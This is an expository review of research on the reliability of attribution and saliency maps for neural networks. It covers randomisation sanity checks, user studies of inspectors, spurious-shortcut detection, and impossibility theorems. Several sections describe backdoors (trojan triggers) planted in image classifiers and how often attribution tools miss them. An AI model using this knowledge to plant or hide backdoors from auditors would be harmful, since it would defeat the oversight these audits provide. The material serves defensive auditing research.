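### Are the tests themselves fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the pictures. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A correct map for the trained network will mark it, and a correct map for a random network may mark it too, because a random network also responds to whatever is in the picture. Similar maps then don't show that the method is insensitive to the network. Many ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle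 and could cause the same problem.

They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network has to respond to something different from a random one:

- telling whole digits from digits whose lower half was missing
- classifying pictures that contained a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or a circle, where one network had to name the digit and another the added shape
- classifying pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label

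Both the gradient method and Guided Backpropagation now produced maps that clearly differed from those for the random network. When a picture contained several objects, both methods highlighted the relevant one.

The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation's maps don't depend on the network at all. The method is still unreliable on an ordinary photograph of one centred animal, where the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing, and a viewer couldn't tell the difference. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed.

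Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the randomisation test. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, some versions of which do badly in the test. They compared it with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which they blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell. The randomisation test favours the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than those two in the deletion test.

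Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For two maps A and B with patch means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A "method" that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result, because its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of the change that counts in their favour may be noise.

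Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should give the lake little relevance both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential when random weights follow them. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for two equally large groups of inputs to one neuron, where the first group is at least ten times as active as the second. If the first group's contribution is positive, the second group's has at most about a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it.

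Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. Because the network's behaviour had changed only partly, a faithful saliency map should not have changed completely.

Binder and colleagues accept that destroying the weights should change the map. They would use the test only to check whether the map changes, not to rank methods by how much it changes. This seems right, and the original warning still applies to a map that hardly changes at all.

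### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks, including attribution, return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the large number of comparisons, found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted emotions.

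The proposed remedy is to run the complete method on a number B of randomised networks and compare the results. This requires a score for how well an explanation fits its network. For attributions, the score could be the correlation between the attributions and what actually happens when someone alters the features. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

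If none of 20 randomised networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Pure noise scores well under SSIM but would gain no advantage in this test, because it would fit the trained network as badly as it fits the randomised ones.

The paper illustrates the test with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some piece of information from a network's internal activations. Probes on the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing at every layer. Yet no layer did significantly better than the corresponding layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. A comparison with guessing alone would have credited BERT with information that was already available in the words. The paper still calls the test a low bar. The test rules out explanations that random computation would also have produced, but several incompatible explanations can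 pass it.

### A shift that leaves every prediction alone

Randomisation shows whether a map changes when it should. A map should also stay the same when nothing about the network's behaviour has changed, and Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with a harmless change to the inputs. They took digit pictures with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and subtracted 1 from every pixel. They then copied the trained network and adjusted the constant terms, or biases, in the first layer to compensate. If the shift is m, a neuron with weights w and bias b₁ gets the new bias b₂ = b₁ − w·m, and

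w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁

Every later layer receives exactly the same numbers as before, so both networks make identical predictions on corresponding pictures.

A linear function of two pixels is enough to show what can go wrong. In this example, the first pixel is white, the second is black, and the score is 3x₁ + x₂.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Input (white, black) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
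| Function | 3x₁ + x₂ | 3x₁ + x₂ + 4 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | (3, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

With the all-zero baseline, the white pixel receives all the attribution in one encoding and none in the other. On the digit network, the gradient map and Guided Backpropagation stayed the same, while LRP and Integrated Gradients with the all-zero baseline changed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline stayed the same under a uniform shift. When the team added a checkerboard pattern instead, Integrated Gradients changed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

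Much of this is again a problem with the baseline, since zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. A user can avoid it by choosing a picture as the baseline and processing it in the same way as the input, which keeps x − x′ the same in both encodings. But the mistake is easy to make because software routinely rescales images before a network receives them. Guided Backpropagation passed this test and did worst in the randomisation tests, so passing one test is little evidence that a method will pass another. People can also deliberately alter an image or a network so that the map changes while the predictions stay the same.

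### Four faults in image classifiers

Random weights are easy to detect without a heatmap because they make a network's accuracy collapse. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included that fault and three others that are harder to spot. The paper sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model, or the inputs the model receives in use. For the training-data faults, the researchers used a small convolutional network that told birds from dogs. It learned from 8,600 pictures and, without any planted fault, classified 94 per cent of test pictures correctly.

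The study tested about fifteen attribution methods. A high structural similarity (SSIM) score is good for the false background but bad for the other faults, because in those cases the maps should differ.

| Planted fault | Maps under comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False background | Map of the faulty network, and a mask of the background | SSIM 0.78 to 0.98 on the relaxed mask |
| 10 per cent of labels flipped | Same training picture, from networks trained with its right label and its wrong one | SSIM 0.73 to 0.99 |
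| Weights reset | Before and after the reset | Guided Backpropagation and its relatives hardly changed while only upper layers were random |
| Foreign inputs | Picture of clothing, from a network trained on clothing and one trained on ImageNet | SSIM 0.12 to 0.87 |

The team pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network on these images. When shown backgrounds without animals, the network still answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97 per cent of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. The maps also put weight on the background.

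The methods' scores depend on which reference mask they are compared with. The strict mask assigns all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. Most methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 against this mask, but two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, scored below 0.08. The relaxed mask weights the background by the map that the same method produces when the animal is absent, so a high score mostly means that adding the animal changed the map very little. VarGrad, one of the two SmoothGrad variants, scored 0.98 on the relaxed mask and 0.075 on the strict one.

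For comparison, random noise had an SSIM close to zero. A stricter comparison would have used a sound network's maps of the same pictures, since a map can put some relevance on a background even when the network doesn't depend on it. The experiment still shows that the methods can detect a shortcut that occupies a known part of the picture. Unlike the inspectors in a 2022 follow-up, the researchers knew where to look.

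Flipping a tenth of the training labels lowered test accuracy from 94 to 88 per cent, but the maps gave almost no sign of the cause. A picture of a dog mislabelled as a bird in the training data had much the same map as when it was labelled correctly. This makes sense because the dog is the main thing in the picture under either label.

The team also briefly tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the network. They ranked the training examples by influence and tested the ranking on 50 mislabelled examples. An inspector working down the ranking would have had to check 11 per cent of the training set on average to find each one, compared with about half in a random order. The team described this as promising but in need of much more testing.

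**Reset weights.** For this fault the team used VGG-16, a larger network trained on ImageNet, and again randomised its weights, starting from the top layer. Other methods shared Guided Backpropagation's failure, including Deconvnet, PatternNet, Deep Taylor and one preset of LRP. All of these methods change the rules for passing relevance backwards and favour positive contributions when combining them.

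Earlier work had proved that when such steps follow one another through many layers, the pattern of the map depends less and less on where the relevance started, until the upper layers affect little more than the map's overall strength. A network separates one class from another in its upper layers, so such a map can miss a fault there entirely. Other versions of LRP follow different rules, so calling something "an LRP map" does not describe it sufficiently.

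**Foreign inputs.** The team gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The maps often looked alike because the outline of a shirt stands out in all of them, but they ranked the pixels' importance in mostly unrelated orders. For the gradient map, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the clothing network and the ImageNet network was 0.57, while the rank correlation was −0.002.

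So the maps differed numerically in a way that was not visible in the pictures. This difference would be hard to use in practice, because finding it requires a map from a network suited to the input, and someone who had such a network would not be relying on the unsuitable one.

### Fifty-four quality testers

A fault can show in a map without changing anyone's decision. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs alongside the predicted breeds and gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

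The models classified ten dog breeds, and one model had no planted fault. A second was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky behind every Chihuahua. A third was trained on completely random labels, which is a much more severe fault than changing a tenth of them. A fourth had random weights in its last layer. In the fifth condition, the model without a fault had to classify breeds it was not trained on.

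People rejected the model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the map. They also rejected the model with a random last layer and the model tested on breeds it had not been trained on. Their reasons were overwhelmingly that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. Anyone who could see that a predicted breed was wrong could reject the model without a heatmap.

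With the false backgrounds, however, the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predicted breeds were presumably right. Participants had to judge by the maps or by the odd settings in the photographs.

| Rating, median (mean) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Model with false backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

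For each kind of map, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the faulty model got a slightly higher average rating than the sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using attributions. That conclusion is too negative about the other two methods, because participants using them rated the defective model about 1.5 to 1.8 points below the sound one. The study had no condition without maps, so it is unclear how much of that gap the maps caused.

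The choice of dogs also matters, because most people can check a predicted breed for themselves, at least roughly. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

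## Hidden shortcuts when the inspector does not know what to look for

Someone who receives a finished model doesn't know which part of a heatmap to check for a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests attribution in this situation. Its example is an engineer checking a network that detects knee arthritis on X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, but the engineer has no reason to suspect tags.

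The team used hand X-rays sorted by the child's stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added an artificial cue to one class, such as the pre-puberty class in the hand X-rays. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

A network does not always learn such a cue, so the team measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to another class, added the cue, and calculated the share that switched to the cue's class. If adding the tag to 100 such hand X-rays changes 90 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

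### Three comparisons between maps

The team computed gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps and compared them by structural similarity (SSIM). They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Maps under comparison | Good value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
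|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged X-ray | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks' maps of a tagged X-ray | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Known-signal detection applies to an inspector who already suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image. All four methods did reasonably well on this measure. The second measure has a confusing name, because a high value means that the faulty network's map looks normal and gives the inspector no cause for concern. A high false-alarm value means that a normal network's map of a tagged image looks like a faulty network's, so the inspector may reject a sound model.

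Guided Backpropagation had the best value for known-signal detection and the worst for the other two. This fits its tendency to highlight edges, since a printed tag has many.

The team also compared the normal network's map of a tagged image with the ideal map of the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the faulty network's 0.65 to 0.81. On dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps were more similar to the ideal map (0.76) than the faulty network's were (0.71). A tag that stands out in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it.

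Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. This conclusion follows for Guided Backpropagation, but the values for the other three methods are 0.35 to 0.39, which means the maps were only weakly similar on the team's scale. The maps might differ because of the shortcut, or just because any two separately trained networks have somewhat different maps. Comparing pairs of normal networks would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

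### Why the cue can be missing from the map

The way attribution works supports this conclusion more strongly. If an image has no tag, there are no tag pixels to score. Suppose a network computes f = a + 5·ReLU(t − 0.5), where a represents the anatomy and t is 1 if the image has a tag and 0 if it doesn't. A sound network computes g = a.

| Input | Output of f | Integrated Gradients for f (a, t) | Output of g | Integrated Gradients for g (a, t) |
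|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged: a = 1, t = 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Tagged: a = 1, t = 1 | 3.5 | (1, 2.5) | 1 | (1, 0) |

Both networks have the same output and the same attribution on the untagged image. The gradient does not reveal the shortcut either, because the part of f that responds to the tag is inactive, so small changes to t have no effect. To see the shortcut, an inspector needs an image that contains the tag and a map for the class that the tag predicts.

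An inspector can come across such an image by chance. Anyone who looked through enough heatmaps of the horse pictures would have seen the copyright tag. But if none of the hospital's test images have tags, even a careful inspector will not find the shortcut.

Blur is hard to find even for an inspector who knows about it. On hand X-rays, known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. Another table in the paper's appendix, with different labels, lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the exact figures may be unreliable. A map could at best highlight the whole background, without showing that the blur mattered rather than the background's colour or contents.

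### Two hundred people and three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), as in their earlier study of quality testers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on irrelevant cues and did not warn the others.

A control group saw only predictions. The other participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, a method that tests a concept the user names. To test "hospital tag", for example, a user collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images using the network's internal activations. TCAV then measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move in the direction of "tag".

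The table gives median ratings. Asterisks mark the conditions that *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* lists as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
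| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. With SmoothGrad, participants gave the faulty model a 3 whether or not they knew about the possible cues. That is one point below both the sound model's rating and the control group's rating of the faulty model, so the maps may have raised some doubts. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily go ahead with a model its testers rated that way.

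TCAV has an advantage here because it scores a named concept, so nobody has to spot it in a picture. But someone does have to think of testing that concept. When the team tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart.

### Information that people cannot see

People may overlook information that the maps contain. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, looked for such information by replacing the human inspector with a classifier that takes an explanation as input and predicts whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut.

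The team used three artifacts: a small square, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 networks of each, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

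The method has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from both kinds of network, the lowest average loss that any such classifier could reach, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. If the two sets are indistinguishable, D is 0 and the loss is one bit, as for a coin toss. If they never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy because their classifiers were seldom good enough for the loss to estimate D.

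One of the team's objections to the 2022 measures is hard to dismiss. They computed all three for an ideal heatmap and for pure noise. Known-signal detection was 1.000 for the ideal map and 0.965 for noise, and the other two measures also barely changed. On their own score, the ideal map reached 0.82 and noise 0.51. (Adebayo and colleagues had reported an SSIM close to zero for random images. The constants in the SSIM formula may explain the contrast, because they push the result towards 1 when the values in a map are small.)

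The table shows the accuracy for Integrated Gradients maps on two collections of computer-drawn shapes. "Unrelated images" contain no artifact and belong to a class that the artifact does not predict.

| Artifact | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | Solid shapes, all images | Solid shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
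| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On the solid shapes, the classifier almost always identified a network with a shortcut from its map of an image without the artifact, although a person would see nothing unusual in the map. The two networks in the toy example above differ only in their response to the tag, but real networks probably differ in other ways too. A network that can recognise a class by its stripe has less need to learn the shape, and this may affect its maps of other images.

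Cardozo and colleagues describe their score as a measure for unknown shortcuts, but they trained the classifier on 70 networks with the same artifact it was supposed to detect. An engineer who could train those networks would not need the classifier, because she could add the artifact to a few images and see whether the predictions change. Testing the classifier on an artifact absent from its training would come closer to the situation of an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut. The experiment does show that a shortcut can change a network's map even when the image doesn't contain the cue.

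### An audit against twelve normal models

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used a method that needs no examples of the fault. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet, which differed only in their random starting point, and compared the maps of 24 abnormal networks with them. For each map they computed an anomaly score:

A = (average distance to the normal networks' maps) / (average distance between two normal networks' maps)

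The distance used to compare maps agrees well with people's judgments of how similar two pictures are. If the map of the network under inspection differs from the normal maps by 0.30 on average, and the normal maps differ from one another by 0.25, A is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2. A method counted as detecting a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network. This adds the comparison between normal networks that the cause-for-concern measure lacked.

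The attribution methods detected nearly all the drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images. Most of these changes also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, so nobody would need heatmaps to notice them. Results for the subtler faults were mixed.

| Fault | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
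| Class number printed on some or all training images | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| One class missing from the training data | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

A network with a backdoor, or trojan, behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the image, and then gives an answer chosen by whoever planted the backdoor.

Integrated Gradients, applied to photographs without printed numbers, detected all four networks with the printed-number shortcut. This supports the finding that maps of clean images carry some information about shortcuts. But the same method missed five of the six backdoors, and an inspector who doesn't know the fault can't know which method to choose.

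Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for the images on which a network misbehaved. They mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that contained the trigger or cue, or came from the missing class, and computed the AUROC. For backdoors, all four attribution methods scored at least 0.94. For the printed numbers, Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 when half of the training images or fewer had numbers, but only 0.42 when all of them did. The researchers did not expect this drop. Perhaps that network's maps were abnormal for every image, so the images with numbers no longer stood out.

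They designed these tests to be easy. In practice, normal networks also differ from one another in architecture and training settings, which would make an unusual map harder to recognise. Half of their backdoors involved altering 30 to 50 per cent of the training images. They therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it.

### Triggers that are in nobody's test set

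A deeper objection, raised in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), is that attribution can only describe how a model treats inputs the user already has. Many failures in use come from features missing from the test set. When the test set does contain such features, examining the model's answers directly may work as well as a heatmap.

The argument is right about rare triggers, as the untagged X-ray illustrates. It is less convincing for a shortcut that appears throughout the available data. The copyright tag, for example, helped the horse classifier on the test images, so the classifier's mistakes on them would not have revealed the tag. Casper and colleagues themselves mention that attributions have helped find adversarial text for language models by guiding a search near an existing example.

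To compare tools, researchers planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. Four used a small picture as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four used a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin. The last four used ordinary objects, such as a fork. The network labelled about 31 per cent of test photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

They then tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained one of the small pictures, an advantage a real inspector would not have. They measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's position. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

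The result depends partly on the measure. An earlier version of the benchmark used the average difference per pixel between the map and a mask of the trigger. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one usually did worse than a blank map. The trigger covers about 8 per cent of the image, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map with a value of 0.5 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has a higher error, about 0.09, although it would show a person where the trigger is. Denain and Steinhardt say the methods in that version could mostly locate the trigger approximately.

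Casper and colleagues recommend feature synthesis, which creates images from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer. It can reveal a trigger that is in nobody's data. They tested nine synthesis methods by showing the created images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. The best method did much better than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, but none led people to the right trigger more than half of the time, and all of them failed when the trigger was a visual style.

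Nobody took the multiple-choice test with heatmaps, so this is not a direct comparison with attribution. The backdoors may also be easier to find than natural faults, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong association.

### Automatic searches in 2026

An automatic search could examine far more maps than a person can. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried using software to cut images into pieces and testing each piece as a concept. The software isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of the examples, and the approach did not work for stripes or blur.

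Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, go further than grouping similar heatmaps. They compare maps from three networks. For a chest X-ray classifier that may be using the patient's sex, these are the classifier itself, a second one trained on data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated, and a third trained to predict sex. The procedure has four steps:

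1. Divide each map into a grid and rank the squares by attribution.
2. Remove from the first and third maps whatever the second map can predict, and correlate what is left. A positive correlation suggests that the classifier looks where a network would look to determine sex.
3. Record how much each square adds to this correlation, and do the same for the correlation between the first and second maps after removing what the third can predict.
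4. Sort the images into groups with similar patterns.

The team tested the method on five image collections. They measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained between 31.5 and 73.8 per cent of the errors, depending on the collection and the type of network. One classifier of hair colour was 87.2 per cent accurate, so it would make about 64 errors on 500 images. The 100 riskiest images would include about 41 of those errors, compared with about 13 in a random selection of 100.

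It is less certain whether the highlighted squares contain the shortcut. If they do, covering them should reduce the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of images, such as men and women with the same diagnosis. The gap shrank by 11.8 percentage points for one chest X-ray network, but it grew for bird classifiers that relied on the background. Weakening the highlighted squares inside the network while strengthening the task-relevant ones worked better, reducing the gap in most cases.

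Before training the other two networks, someone has to name a suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex or the hospital. Achara and colleagues suggest using other software to propose candidates. Their method adds information about where a suspected shortcut appears and which images it affects.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, come closer to searching for shortcuts without knowing in advance what they might be. They silence random parts of a recording, measure how the classifier's output changes, and keep the tenth of the recording that affects the output most. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in these fragments. A text model then reduces the descriptions from 30 recordings of a class to five recurring concepts, and a concept counts only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least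 three of the six audio models.

The team trained classifiers on recordings in which one kind of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They then tested each classifier with and without the accompanying sound to find out which of these shortcuts the classifiers had learned. Recall here means the average of the rates at which a classifier recognises the target sound and correctly rejects other sounds.

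| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Related concept (models in agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

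Each of the first four classifiers had learned its shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts clearly, but described the wind so vaguely that someone would have to listen to the recordings. It raised no false alarm for the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on the clock. None of the accompanying sounds appeared among the concepts for five classifiers trained on recordings without them.

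Unlike the participants in the 2022 study, the audio models needed no hint about which cue to look for. However, they were given recordings that contained the cue, and the engineer with untagged X-rays has no such examples. The test was also small, with only five pairs of sounds, and "no false alarms" refers only to the sounds that the team had planted. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list included "Beep" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "Beep" to music cut off abruptly and "Explosion" to a misheard burst of clapping. They knew to look for laughter, but an inspector would have to investigate every unexpected word on the list.

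## Two models with the same attribution and different behaviour

The toy network that relied on a hospital tag got the same attribution as the sound one on an untagged X-ray, because the two networks differed only on images with a tag. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that an attribution can be an unreliable guide to a network's behaviour even on inputs close to the one it explains. Their result covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method with two common properties.

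### Reading an attribution as a test

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise their score. (Advice on such questions is called algorithmic recourse.) Someone who has only the attribution needs a rule for inferring the true answer, yes or no, from it. The rule could be simple, such as "say yes if income has a positive attribution", or it could combine the attributions of all the features, and it could even involve chance. Bilodeau and colleagues treat any such rule as a hypothesis test.

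A test's sensitivity is the probability that it returns yes when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it returns no when the correct answer is no. Here both are worst-case values, meaning the lowest such probability among all models for which the correct answer is yes (for sensitivity) or no (for specificity).

A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and always says yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Someone who says yes at random 70 per cent of the time has 0.7 and 0.3. For guesses like these the two numbers always add up to 1, and the theorem says that no test based on the attribution can do better:

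specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### Why the theorem holds

The method must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It must also be linear, so that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. The proof needs this for models that add up separate functions of single features, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) and so on. If each function also gives nothing to the features it ignores, as is the case for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, feature j receives

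φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baseline

This formula contains the function's value at the input and its average elsewhere, but not its slope or anything else about its behaviour near the input.

There are two further assumptions. The class of possible models must include some that behave one way near the input and quite differently further away, which is easily true of neural networks. The baseline must also include some inputs outside the neighbourhood in question. An all-black image or a sample of the training data usually meets this condition.

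With a single feature, the argument goes like this:

1. Take two models that give the applicant the same score. Near the applicant's income, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other.
2. Leave both models as they are in that neighbourhood, but bend the second one further away until its average over the baseline equals the first one's. If a tenth of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, raising the output there by 20 raises the average by 2.
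3. The two models now have the same attribution, so any test must treat them alike. If it says yes with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

With more features, the same bending works on each gⱼ separately.

Switching to another method with the same properties does not help, because the formula for φⱼ is the same for all such methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

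SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both requirements in the theorem, so Sarpong and Commey misreport it when they describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time. But satisfying both requirements doesn't make the scores answer the user's question.

### A parabola and a straight line

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with one variable, in which even the sign of the attribution is misleading. The model is f(x) = a·x² − x, the input is x = 1, and the baseline consists of the two points −0.866 and 0.866. Both points have a square of 0.75 and their average is 0, so the average output on the baseline is 0.75a. The output at the input is a − 1. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the attribution:

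attribution = (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

The slope at x = 1, which determines whether a small increase in x raises or lowers the output, is 2a − 1.

| a | Attribution | Slope | Do the signs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1 | No |
| 3 | −0.25 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 | 9 | Yes |

The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 4. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31 per cent of the time.

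The attribution is positive only when a is above 4, which happens about three times in 100,000 under this distribution. Going by its sign therefore means answering "the output falls" almost every time, which is right 69 per cent of the time because the slope is negative that often.

The size of the attribution is more useful than its sign if the form of the model is known. If the form is a·x² − x, one can work out a from the attribution, and then the slope at x = 1, which is 8 times the attribution, plus 7. This doesn't work if the model could have a different form. At x = 1, the parabola x² − x and the straight line 0.75 − 0.75x both have an output of 0 and an attribution of −0.75, but the parabola has a slope of 1 and the line has a slope of −0.75. The prediction and the attribution together are therefore not enough to determine whether the output will rise or fall as x increases from 1.

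### How much this matters for trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, so it shows only that any given test will fail on some models, and training might rarely produce such models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, with ten retrained networks for each, and compared the behaviour implied by the attributions with the networks' actual behaviour on 20 test examples. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did better on tabular data than on images. So the failure also occurs in trained networks that weren't built to produce it, although eight datasets can't show how common it is elsewhere.

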